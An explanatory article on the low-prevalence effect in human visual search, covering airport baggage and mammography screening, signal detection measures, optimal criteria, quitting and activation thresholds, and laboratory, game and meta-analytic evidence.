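# The low-prevalence effect in human visual search and inspection

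## What the effect is and how detection is measured

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A target is whatever the searcher is looking for, such as a tumour in a mammogram or a gun in a suitcase, and prevalence is the share of examined cases that contain one. Psychologists study the effect mainly through visual search, the task of finding one item among many. The effect matters most in jobs where people examine many images for something that is rarely there.

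Threats can be far more common in tests of airport screeners than at real checkpoints. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, gave 124 certified screeners 128 X-ray images of passenger bags to judge. Half of the images contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or explosive material. The TSA (2024), the agency that screens passengers at US airports, found 5,028 firearms among more than 678 million passengers in the first nine months of 2024, or about seven per million. The rate per bag is even lower. The TSA (2025) found 6,678 firearms in the whole of that year, and Passenger Terminal Today, a trade magazine, puts the number of carry-on items at over two billion, which makes roughly one firearm per 300,000 items. These counts leave out the guns that screeners missed and other forbidden objects, so the prevalence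 of all threats together must be higher, but it could not plausibly be near one bag in two.

### The usual test, and how rare targets are at work

To test for the effect, researchers run the same search task at two prevalences, keeping the targets and surrounding clutter the same. About half of the images contain a target in one condition, and only 1 to 10% do in the other. Searchers show the effect if they miss a larger share of the targets in the low-prevalence condition. For instance, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared prevalences of 10% and 50%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications that compared a low prevalence, usually between 2 and 5%, with one of 40 to 60%. It reports that, across many tasks, the change in prevalence alone can raise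 the miss rate from 10% to 30 or 40%.

Even a prevalence of 2% is high compared with real screening. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, a prevalence of 0.3 to 0.4%. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, put the figure at about 0.5%. They add that one sign of possible cancer, a distortion in the architecture of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, or less than 1 in 2,000.

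Laboratory studies generally go no lower than a few per cent prevalence, mostly because a reliable miss rate requires many targets and rare targets accumulate slowly. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 2,000 trials at 2% prevalence yield 40 targets. Collecting 40 cancers at the prevalence of screening mammography would take more than 11,000 images, and Wolfe notes that radiologists read thousands of cases in a year, not in an afternoon. Most of the controlled evidence therefore concerns targets that are several times as common as cancer in a screening clinic and thousands of times as common as guns in hand luggage.

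Many airports deliberately make threats more common in X-ray images. Their machines run threat image projection, software that inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether their response was right. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports do this to raise prevalence, to give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and to measure hit rates. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied a cabin-baggage system that projected a threat into one bag in 50. These fictional threats were nearly all the threats its screeners saw.

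### Four outcomes and two rates

A yes-or-no search decision has four possible outcomes. The table scales the average result of the test by Sterchi and colleagues to 200 bags. The 122 screeners they analyzed, out of 124, found 70% of the threats and wrongly stopped 7% of the harmless bags.

| | Screener reports a threat | Screener passes the bag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bags with a threat | 70 hits | 30 misses |
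| 100 bags without a threat | 7 false alarms | 93 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of bags with a threat, here 70%, and the miss rate is the remaining 30%. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless bags, here 7%. Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, so a change in the mix of bags does not by itself alter any of them. If the same screeners kept the same hit and false alarm rates while examining 10,000 bags, of which 100 held a threat, they would still have 70 hits and 30 misses, along with 693 false alarms and 9,207 correct rejections. In practice, people's hit rates fall when targets become rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

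Other figures change with the proportion of bags that contain a target, even when skill does not, and they can mislead. In the set of 200 bags, a screener's alarm is right 91% of the time (70 of 77), but in the set of 10,000 it is right 9% of the time (70 of 763). Overall accuracy is a worse guide, because a screener who passed every bag unseen would be right for half of the bags in the first set and 99% in the second. The total number of misses can also fall while the miss rate rises. Searchers make 50 misses if they miss 10% of 500 targets, but only seven if they miss 35% of 20.

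Filling in the table requires knowing which cases contain a target, and in real work often nobody knows. Wolfe points out that a patient whose cancer the radiologist missed may leave the clinic without the researcher ever learning of the error. Even the bottom row is uncertain, because it is hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious. This is the main reason people plant known targets when they want to measure inspectors' performance.

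A single image may also produce several outcomes. On a cervical smear with thousands of cells, a cytologist can mark one abnormal cell correctly (a hit), overlook another (a miss) and mark a healthy one (a false alarm). For such tasks researchers use "free-response" methods, which work with the number of false alarms instead of their proportion. Most experiments on prevalence avoid this complication by asking for one answer per image.

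### Signal detection theory

A hit rate depends on both how well a person can tell targets from harmless items and how ready the person is to say yes. Anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by stopping every bag. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions, uses the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate to measure the two separately.

The model assumes that an observer gets some amount of evidence for a target from an image, and that a single number can represent it. The evidence is noisy because some harmless bags contain a hairdryer that looks like a pistol, and some pistols lie edge-on and are hard to recognize. Across many harmless bags, the evidence forms a bell-shaped curve. Bags with a threat form a second bell-shaped curve, further along the scale because they yield more evidence on average. The two curves overlap, so no rule can sort all the bags correctly.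 The observer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds it. The hit rate is the part of the threat curve above the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the part of the harmless curve above it.

Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the two rates:

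d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a proportion of 0.50, about +1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16. A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell targets from non-targets. A c of zero means that the observer has no bias toward either answer, and a positive c means that the observer requires more evidence before reporting a target and so reports fewer of them.

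For the screeners in the table, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.07) is −1.48, so their d′ is 0.52 + 1.48 = 2.0 and their c is −½ (0.52 − 1.48) = 0.48. They separate the two kinds of bag fairly well and lean towards letting bags through.

Two different changes could lower these screeners' hit rate to about 50%. If they discriminate as well as before but raise their criterion to 1.0, the model predicts a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If they keep their criterion but their d′ falls to 1.0, it predicts a hit rate of 51% and a false alarm rate of 16%. Misses are almost the same in both cases, but false alarms fall in the first and rise in the second, so a study that reports only misses cannot show which change occurred. In the 62 comparisons that Caruso and colleagues pooled, searchers adopted a clearly higher criterion when targets were rare, and d′ showed no consistent change. A higher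 criterion is not necessarily a mistake, because the best criterion depends on prevalence and on the consequences of each kind of error.

The word "sensitivity" often causes confusion. As Wolfe notes, it means the hit rate in medicine but usually means d′ in psychology. In the first case above, a physician would correctly report that sensitivity had fallen from 70% to 50%, and a psychologist would correctly report that it had stayed at 2.0. In medicine, "specificity" is the share of target-free cases that the reader correctly clears, or one minus the false alarm rate.

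### Where the measures can go wrong

The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide, but for X-ray images of baggage they probably are not. Sterchi and colleagues asked screeners for confidence ratings, which show how hits and false alarms trade off at several cut-offs. They estimated that the spread of the harmless curve is 0.5 to 0.6 times that of the threat curve, probably because prohibited items vary greatly in difficulty. In a separate experiment, they told 31 screeners to decide as they would at work in some blocks, and in others to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 screeners who responded to the second instruction, the hit rate for familiar threats rose from 79% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, but d<sub>a</sub>, a measure that allows for the unequal widths, barely changed.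 They looked at the targets about as often under both instructions.

The bias reverses and inflates d′ when people become more cautious about saying yes, as they do when targets are rare. Screeners with the table's 70% hit rate and 7% false-alarm rate have a d′ of 2.0 by the standard formula. If the ratio between the widths is 0.6 and they raise their criterion until false alarms fall to 2%, their hit rate drops to about 57% and the formula gives a d′ of 2.2, even though their ability has not changed. A small rise in d′ at low prevalence is therefore weak evidence that people see rare targets better, and it could mask a real loss of discriminability. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating d<sub>a</sub> alongside d′, though they warn that the ratio may differ in other tasks and for weaker observers.

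Having few targets can also distort d′. The function z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%, so researchers replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Under a common rule, which Caruso and colleagues applied, a searcher who finds all N targets is assigned a hit rate of 1 − 1/(2N). This is 99.5% with 100 targets but 87.5% with four, the number in 200 trials at 2% prevalence. A flawless searcher therefore gets a lower d′ simply because there were fewer targets.

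In operational screening, the false alarm rate may not be available. Hofer and Schwaninger found that a valid rate could not be calculated from the records of cabin-baggage projection. When a screener stopped a bag with no projected threat, the system logged an alarm even if the bag held a real knife, and it kept no record of bags that the screener correctly passed. The rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% among 333 screeners, so they differed in how readily they stopped bags. Yet many airports use the hit rate on projected threats to decide who needs retraining, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues. A screener who stops many bags will have a high hit rate even if they are no better at telling threats from harmless items.

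### Three lines of research

Concern about rare targets arose separately in three fields. The first was the study of vigilance, in which people watch for long periods for occasional brief signals, such as blips on a radar screen. Colquhoun and Baddeley varied the probability of a signal in experiments published in 1967 and 1969, and Caruso and colleagues read this work as showing that probability affects only the criterion. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones as a way to help people monitoring radar and industrial inspectors. In radiology, Harold Kundel argued from 1982 onwards that prevalence could bias readers' decisions. That made it hard to interpret hit rates from enriched test sets, in which disease is far more common than in the clinic. Visual search researchers, who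 had normally put a target in 50% or 100% of their displays, took up the problem last, beginning with a 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner.

Results from vigilance tasks do not automatically apply to search. A radar blip vanishes, so a watcher who doesn't respond in time misses it, whereas a mammogram or an X-ray of a bag stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Some jobs fall between the two. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, give the example of lifeguards, who continuously watch a changing scene for a rare event. When the image stays on the screen, the searcher, unlike the radar watcher, must decide when to stop looking. A searcher who stops early may never look at the target, and one who looks straight at it may still want more evidence before reporting it. Both count as misses in the table, and they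 cannot be distinguished using d′ or c.

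## What theory predicts for rare targets

People who miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare may be deciding sensibly. If nearly every bag is harmless, a doubtful shape is more likely to be a hairdryer than a pistol, so a screener who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should let more doubtful shapes through. Signal detection theory predicts how much more evidence the screener should require before reporting a target, which gives a benchmark for real searchers. But it treats each image as one decision and leaves out the choice of when to stop looking, so psychologists have added a second threshold for that choice.

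### The best criterion

The best decision depends on the prevalence, p, and on what each outcome is worth. Suppose that a hit has the value V<sub>H</sub> and a correct rejection the value V<sub>CR</sub>, while a miss costs C<sub>M</sub> and a false alarm costs C<sub>FA</sub>. An observer who gets the evidence x from an image can expect, on average, these gains from the two answers:

gain from "yes" = P(target | x) × V<sub>H</sub> − P(no target | x) × C<sub>FA</sub>

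gain from "no" = P(no target | x) × V<sub>CR</sub> − P(target | x) × C<sub>M</sub>

Here P(target | x) is the probability that the image contains a target, given the evidence. "Yes" is the better answer when the first gain exceeds the second, which happens when

P(target | x) / P(no target | x) > (V<sub>CR</sub> + C<sub>FA</sub>) / (V<sub>H</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>)

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, splits the left-hand side into two factors. One is the odds of a target before anyone sees the image, p/(1 − p). The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence x is if the image contains a target than if it doesn't. Moving the prior odds to the right gives the rule. The observer should report a target when the likelihood ratio exceeds

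β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(V<sub>CR</sub> + C<sub>FA</sub>) / (V<sub>H</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>)]

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule, with costs written as negative values.

To find where β lies on the scale of evidence, take two bell curves of equal width and put zero at the midpoint between them. The harmless curve then peaks at −d′/2 and the target curve at +d′/2. Dividing the height of the target curve at x by the height of the harmless curve, and taking the natural logarithm, leaves d′ × x. The best cut-off is the point where this equals ln β:

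c = ln β / d′

If all four payoffs are equal, β equals the odds against a target. The table shows the results for an observer with a d′ of 3, who separates targets from non-targets well. The miss rate is the area under the target curve below c.

| Prevalence | β | Best criterion c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.73 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.53 | 51% | 0.1% |

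This observer sees equally well in all three rows and makes the best possible decisions, yet misses half of the targets at 1% prevalence. In 10,000 images with 100 targets, keeping the neutral criterion (c = 0) would produce about seven misses and 660 false alarms. The best criterion produces 51 misses and 12 false alarms, less than a tenth as many errors in total.

Prevalence matters more when the evidence is weaker, because the formula divides by d′. At 1% prevalence, the best criterion gives a miss rate of 20% when d′ is 4. When d′ is 2, about that of the airport screeners Sterchi and colleagues tested, the miss rate is 90%. People should therefore rely more on prevalence when targets are harder to see, which is why Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026), in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, apply Bayesian decision theory to partly hidden displays.

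Real searchers move their criterion in the predicted direction, though not always as far. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) asked 15 novices to look for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The average d′ was 3.6 at both 6% and 94% prevalence. With equal payoffs, the best criterion would be about 0.76 at the lower prevalence and −0.76 at the higher one, but the novices' criteria were 0.6 and −0.3. When asked after each block, the novices estimated the prevalence fairly accurately, at 7% and 92% on average. The criterion of 0.6 is a rough estimate because the low-prevalence block had only 18 targets, but the shortfall at high prevalence is large.

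### What a miss would have to cost

The assumption of equal payoffs is reasonable for a student in a laboratory. In the experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, misses and false alarms both led to a message on the screen. The assumption is poor for an airport. Landy points out that a false alarm there leads to a closer search of a suitcase and an annoyed passenger, while a miss can lead to an attempt to blow up the plane.

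For the criterion to stay neutral, β must equal 1, so the payoff ratio has to offset the odds against a target. If correct answers have no value of their own, then at 1% prevalence the penalty for a miss must be 99 times the penalty for a false alarm. At 0.3%, the lower figure for cancers in screening mammography, the ratio must be about 330. At one firearm per 300,000 carry-on items, it must be about 300,000.

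At 1% prevalence and a d′ of 3, the best criterion lies below zero if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as missing a bomb on a plane could easily be. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best criterion is −0.77, which gives a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 23%. If the two errors are equally bad, an equally able and rational screener should miss about half of the threats.

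Misses at low prevalence therefore don't prove carelessness, but they may still be poor decisions. A screener who misses half of the threats is deciding well only if misses and false alarms matter about equally, which depends on whose interests count. A missed bomb mostly harms the airport and its passengers, whereas the screener has to deal with every false alarm immediately, by searching a bag while the queue grows. A criterion that suits the screener may be bad for the airport.

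The logarithm of β is the sum of a prevalence term and a payoff term, so prevalence and payoffs each move the criterion by their own amount. For screeners and radiologists, the rarity of targets calls for a high criterion, while the harm from a miss calls for a low one. Landy interprets the evidence as showing that people are poor at choosing the best criterion when the odds are far from even. People do respond to incentives, as the theory predicts. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect when people search for several targets of differing prevalence.

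### A second threshold for giving up

A single criterion cannot explain why people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. At 6% prevalence, novices in the luggage task of Ishibashi and colleagues took an average of 1.2 seconds to answer that a bag held no weapon, compared with 1.5 seconds at 50% and 2.7 seconds at 94%. In signal detection theory, the criterion applies to evidence the observer already has, so it does not determine how long the observer keeps gathering evidence.

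Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed a model with two thresholds, one for deciding what an item is and one for ending the search. It breaks a search into a repeating cycle:

1. Attention selects an item. Guidance, the steering of attention towards items that share features with the expected target, brings the likelier items forward.
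2. The searcher weighs the evidence about that item against a criterion. If the evidence is strong enough, the searcher answers "present" and the search ends.
3. If it is too weak, the searcher rejects the item. Meanwhile a quitting signal has been growing since the search began. Once it reaches the quitting threshold, the searcher answers "absent".
4. If the signal is still below the threshold, attention moves to another item.

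Rare targets raise the criterion in the second step and lower the quitting threshold in the third. This criterion applies to one item at a time, whereas researchers calculate c from answers about whole images. A high c can therefore come from strict judgements of single items, early quitting, or both.

Stopping a search slightly earlier can cause many more misses. Suppose an image has 12 items, the target is equally likely to be any of them, and the searcher recognises 95% of the targets they inspect. A searcher who inspects all 12 items misses 5% of targets. If they stop after nine, they inspect the target only three times in four, so their hit rate falls to 0.75 × 0.95, or 71%, and their miss rate rises to 29%. Good guidance would reduce the number of added misses, because the three uninspected items would be the least likely to be the target.

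Stopping early can be as rational as raising the criterion. After a searcher has checked nine of 12 items and found nothing, the chance that the other three include a target is about one in five at 50% prevalence, but only about one in 400 at 1%. Checking them takes the same time in both cases, so at low prevalence a searcher with many more images to examine has good reason to move on, unless a miss would be very serious.

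The two thresholds predict the same rise in misses and differ in almost everything else:

| | Higher criterion for each item | Lower quitting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | More identification errors: the searcher inspects the target and rejects it | More search errors: the searcher never inspects the target |
| False alarms | Clearly fewer | Slightly fewer, because the searcher inspects fewer items that could deceive |
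| Time to answer "absent" | Little change | Shorter |
| Time to answer "present" | Longer, if evidence about an item builds up gradually | Little change, or shorter as late finds disappear |

Wolfe and Van Wert tested the model by changing prevalence continuously. According to Ishibashi and colleagues, prevalence fell in a smooth wave from 100% to zero over 500 trials, then rose back to 100% over the next 500. Wolfe and Van Wert calculated error rates, response times and the criterion for each block of 50 trials. Because each prevalence occurred once on the way down and once on the way up, they could also see how quickly people adjusted.

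The criterion and the time to answer "absent" varied with prevalence, but d′ and the time to answer "present" did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects two parameters, and that a model with only one overall criterion does not fit. Prevalence also affected errors most when targets were rare, but response times most when targets were very common. Ishibashi and colleagues later found a similar pattern with fixed prevalences. Between 6% and 50%, misses fell by nine percentage points and "absent" answers slowed by 0.3 seconds, but between 50% and 94%, misses fell by only four points and "absent" answers slowed by 1.2 seconds. A single threshold would not easily produce both the error and response-time patterns.

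The evidence on the speed of "present" answers is less consistent. Ishibashi and colleagues found them reliably slower at 6% prevalence than at 50%, which is compatible with the table if a stricter criterion takes longer to satisfy. Wolfe and Van Wert found no such change.

The experiment also showed that people need time to learn how common targets are, whereas the formula for β treats prevalence as known. Performance lagged behind changes in prevalence, so the same prevalence produced different results when it was falling than when it was rising. Wolfe and Van Wert estimated from the size of the lag that people judge prevalence over about four dozen trials.

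### Where the two-threshold model falls short

In the model, searchers always answer "absent" when they find no target, so every false alarm must come from mistaking a harmless item for a target. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, showed that people also guess that a target is present. They analysed the answers of 39 students who looked for a T among L-like shapes in displays of 24 items. On two-thirds of the trials, the display vanished after the student had looked at five or ten places.

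After five such pauses, the students had inspected about three items. They answered "present" for 6% of target-free displays at 10% prevalence, 34% at 50% and 68% at 90%. They had little chance to mistake one of three items for a target, so most of these answers were probably guesses. The students guessed "present" less often when they had seen more of the display, and the frequency of these guesses was close to the probability that a target was among the uninspected items. This strategy made sophisticated use of prevalence but did not maximize accuracy. At 90% prevalence, a target is still much more likely than not after three inspections have failed to find one, so students would have been right more often if they had always answered "present" at that point.

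Guessing makes false alarms harder to interpret, since a drop at low prevalence may reflect fewer guesses rather than a stricter criterion. Peltier and Becker concede that cutting a search short may make people guess when they otherwise would not. When the students could stop whenever they liked, they inspected 7.3 of the 24 items at 10% prevalence, 9.6 at 50% and 12.9 at 90%, which fits the quitting threshold well. People seldom guess "present" when targets are rare, so guessing is mainly a problem for the model's account of common targets.

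Tasks that offer no chance to quit pose a more serious challenge. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary still displays with a 24-minute stream of letters drifting across the screen. People watching the stream pressed a key when they saw a target and had no key for "absent". If early quitting causes much of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should be smaller in the moving task. It was about as large as in the still displays, with targets at 10% and 40% prevalence.

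In a second experiment, people looked for Ts and Ls at the same time, with one letter at 10% prevalence and the other at 40%. Quitting early would increase misses equally for both letters, because the searcher abandons the whole display. But people missed a larger share of the rarer letter, in both still and moving displays.

Becker and colleagues suggest that an activation threshold explains these results better. In their account, the visual system first gives every item an activation, a rough score for how much it resembles the target. The searcher then inspects only items that score high enough. When targets are rare, the required score rises and fewer items qualify, so "absent" answers are faster and misses are more common even if the searcher never decides to give up. The account also works for items shown in a stream, since each new item either qualifies or does not.

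These experiments are compatible with part of the two-threshold model. The second experiment is evidence against quitting as the cause of the difference between the two letters, but the model's other threshold could still explain it, because people can apply a stricter criterion to the rarer letter. The still displays stayed on screen for six seconds whatever key people pressed, so quitting early saved no time. The comparison may therefore understate how much quitting contributes in an ordinary search, where the next image appears as soon as the searcher answers.

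### Why d′ can change when ability does not

Unequal curves bias d′ by an amount that depends on the ratio of their widths. If the harmless curve is s times as wide as the target curve, the hit rate and false alarm rate follow this line as the criterion moves:

z(hit rate) = a + s × z(false alarm rate)

where a depends on ability alone. Subtracting z(false alarm rate) from both sides gives

d′ = a − (1 − s) × z(false alarm rate)

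If s is 1, the last term is zero and d′ measures only ability. If s is below 1, caution inflates d′ because it reduces false alarms, which makes z(false alarm rate) more negative.

A common estimate of s, 0.6, comes from experiments with simulated baggage that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. According to Sterchi and colleagues, the average results at different prevalences lay close to a line with that slope. Two later papers by different sets of researchers reported similar slopes, and Wolfe and Van Wert's data gave a slope of 0.56. These estimates depend on the assumption that prevalence moves only the criterion, which conflicts with the two-threshold model. Sterchi and colleagues' similar estimate from confidence ratings does not need this assumption, because prevalence stayed at 50% throughout.

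Their recommended measure, d<sub>a</sub>, removes the bias by weighting the false alarm rate:

d<sub>a</sub> = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The second bracket equals a, so d<sub>a</sub> stays constant when only the criterion moves. However, calculating d<sub>a</sub> requires a value for the slope s, and 0.6 cannot be correct in every case. For an observer who barely detects targets, a slope of 0.6 would imply a higher false-alarm rate than hit rate at some criteria. Sterchi and colleagues therefore expect the slope to approach 1 as the task becomes harder.

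Unequal widths also reduce the rise in misses predicted for an ideal observer at low prevalence. The formula c = ln β / d′ no longer applies, so the best cut-off has to be calculated directly from the two curves. Suppose s is 0.6 and the peaks are 2.4 target-curve standard deviations apart. With equal payoffs, the best cut-off gives a miss rate of about 8% at 50% prevalence and 32% at 1%, compared with 7% and 51% in the earlier example. The rise is smaller because, when the target curve is wide, some targets give far stronger evidence than any harmless item does, and even a very cautious observer reports those.

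Early quitting, by contrast, lowers d′. If each harmless item has a 0.5% chance of passing for a target, a searcher who inspects only nine of 12 items has a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of 0.6, compared with about 3.2 and zero when inspecting all 12. The values calculated from hits and false alarms would therefore suggest poorer discrimination and a stricter criterion, even though the searcher judges each inspected item exactly as before.

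The two distortions can offset each other in d′. Caruso and colleagues found an average difference in d′ between medium and low prevalence of 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. A pure change of criterion would produce this result if the curves were equally wide, but so would early quitting if unequal widths happened to offset the loss in d′. One earlier study found a lower d′ at lower prevalence, which Sterchi and colleagues take as a sign of a slope above 1, but early quitting would explain it too. Records of where people looked can help separate these explanations, since a searcher who quits early leaves more targets uninspected.

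## Laboratory experiments on how misses rise as targets become rarer

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed volunteers artificial images of packed luggage and asked whether each one contained a tool. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also answered "absent" faster when tools were rare.

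These volunteers changed their behaviour less than an observer who maximises accuracy probably would. The table compares their misses with those of the two accuracy-maximising observers from the earlier examples, one with curves of equal width and one with a narrower harmless curve. The comparison assumes that the volunteers were unbiased at 50% prevalence, where both observers miss about as many targets as the volunteers did.

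| Prevalence | Volunteers' misses | Best observer, equal widths | Best observer, unequal widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% | 18% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% | 32% |

With equal widths, the volunteers moved their criterion about two-thirds of the way to the best value. At 1% prevalence they acted as if the odds against a tool were about 19 to 1 rather than the actual 99 to 1. They would also have acted this way if they knew the odds but thought a miss about five times as bad as a false alarm. With unequal widths, they moved their criterion almost all the way. The experiment is therefore no evidence that people overreact to rarity, and whether they underreact depends on the widths of the curves. Both comparisons also rest on the assumption that a single criterion explains every miss. The faster "absent" answers suggest that some of the volunteers stopped looking too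 soon, in which case their criterion moved less than these figures imply.

The volunteers' miss rate rose by a similar amount for each tenfold fall in prevalence. The fall from 50% to 10% added nine percentage points, equivalent to 13 points per tenfold fall, and the fall from 10% to 1% added 14. Three averages are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern matters for real screening, where targets are often rarer than 1%. If the pattern continued, people would miss about 44% of the tools at a prevalence of 0.1%.

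Researchers have since found the effect in many other kinds of search. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list searches for letters, road hazards, moving targets, weapons in luggage, and signs of disease in mammograms and pictures of skin. The effect occurs even when people look for a horizontal line among vertical ones, a target that normally stands out at once. Miss rates can also exceed 30%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people in other experiments have missed 40% or more of targets when prevalence was 10% or lower.

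### When only one kind of target is rare

At 0.1% prevalence, a volunteer has to judge about 1,000 images for every target, so measuring a hit rate takes many trials. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game. Players search simulated X-ray images of carry-on luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden object, including guns, dynamite, scissors and oversized bottles. An object that appears in 0.1% of searches turns up 20,000 times in 20 million searches, enough to measure its hit rate precisely.

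Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), a news release from Duke University, where Mitroff and Biggs worked, reports 20 million searches between December 2012 and March 2013. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports about 200 million. Both give the same hit rates. Thirty of the 78 kinds of object each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches, and players found them only 27% of the time. Players found objects that appeared in more than 1% of searches 92% of the time.

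*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that the logarithm of an object's frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in hit rates across objects (adjusted R² = 0.92). Under this relationship, halving an object's frequency lowers its hit rate by the same number of percentage points whether the object was fairly common or already rare. The relationship cannot hold at every frequency, because hit rates cannot go above 100% or below zero. It gives little information about hit rates for objects as rare as guns in real hand luggage, which are hundreds of times rarer than the game's 0.15% threshold.

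The game separates the rarity of a particular target from the rarity of targets overall, which most laboratory tests combine. When people look for only one kind of target, making it rare also makes "yes" answers rare, so the misses could come from boredom, a general reluctance to say yes or a habit of pressing the "absent" key. In the game, half of the searches contained a forbidden object, so players had to respond often, yet they missed nearly three-quarters of the rarest objects. Mitroff told Medical Xpress that neither overall vigilance nor the frequency of players' responses could explain the result.

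The game data alone cannot rule out that the rare objects were harder to find for other reasons. They may have been smaller, or harder to tell from harmless ones. Such differences could explain the close fit with frequency only if they were correlated with frequency, but a game's designers might well make the hardest objects the rarest. Players also had little chance to learn what the rare objects looked like. An object that appears in 0.15% of searches turns up once in 667, and many of the 30 were rarer still.

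Experiments that vary how often the same target appears remove the first of these problems. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target, which differed from the other items in either colour or orientation. Colour targets were more common in one condition and orientation targets in the other. People missed a larger share of each kind when it was the rarer one. They also missed far more orientation targets than colour targets overall, so differences between targets can be large and are a serious concern in the game data. Most people need little practice to recognise a colour or a tilt, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause of the effect in this task.

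The average miss rate for the two kinds of target was about the same in both conditions, because people missed the rarer kind more often and the more common kind less often, by roughly the same amount. This fits Mitroff's explanation for the game, that players adjusted their search to the frequency of each object and gave rare ones a low priority. The strategy does little harm if all targets matter equally, but it is dangerous when the rare target is a bomb and the common one is a bottle of water.

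Other experiments with several targets had similar results. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* uses data from a search for two T shapes among L shapes. One T appeared in 45% of the displays and the other in 5%, so half of the displays contained a target, and people were less likely to find the rarer T. Becker and colleagues found the same in the experiments described earlier, which used letters at 10% and 40% prevalence. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two favoured different targets.

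People therefore still miss a rare kind of target more often when targets overall are common, and a good overall hit rate can hide these misses. The 30 rarest objects together appeared in at most 4.5% of the game's searches. If each bag held no more than one forbidden object, these 30 made up less than a tenth of all targets, so finding 27% of them instead of 92% would lower a player's overall hit rate by less than six percentage points.

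The same thing could happen in real screening. Some signs of cancer are far rarer in mammograms than cancer itself, and airport screeners find pocket knives and wrongly packed medicines more often than guns. The screeners' hit rate for guns may therefore depend on how rare guns are, as well as on how rarely they find anything forbidden.

The game's hit rates do not show whether players demanded more evidence for the rare objects or were worse at recognising them. Calculating d′ for each kind of object requires a separate false alarm rate for each, but a player who stops a harmless bag may not have mistaken anything in it for a particular object. Experiments can solve this problem by giving people a separate key for each target. Caruso and colleagues included experiments with several targets in their meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, only if the experiments used separate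 keys.

### The pooled experiments

Caruso and colleagues looked for experiments comparing a prevalence of 1 to 30% with one of 40 to 60%. The 29 publications they could use include neither the 2005 luggage experiment nor the phone game, so their result is largely a separate check on both.

To combine experiments with different tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative g for the criterion means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare.

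| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| d′ | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

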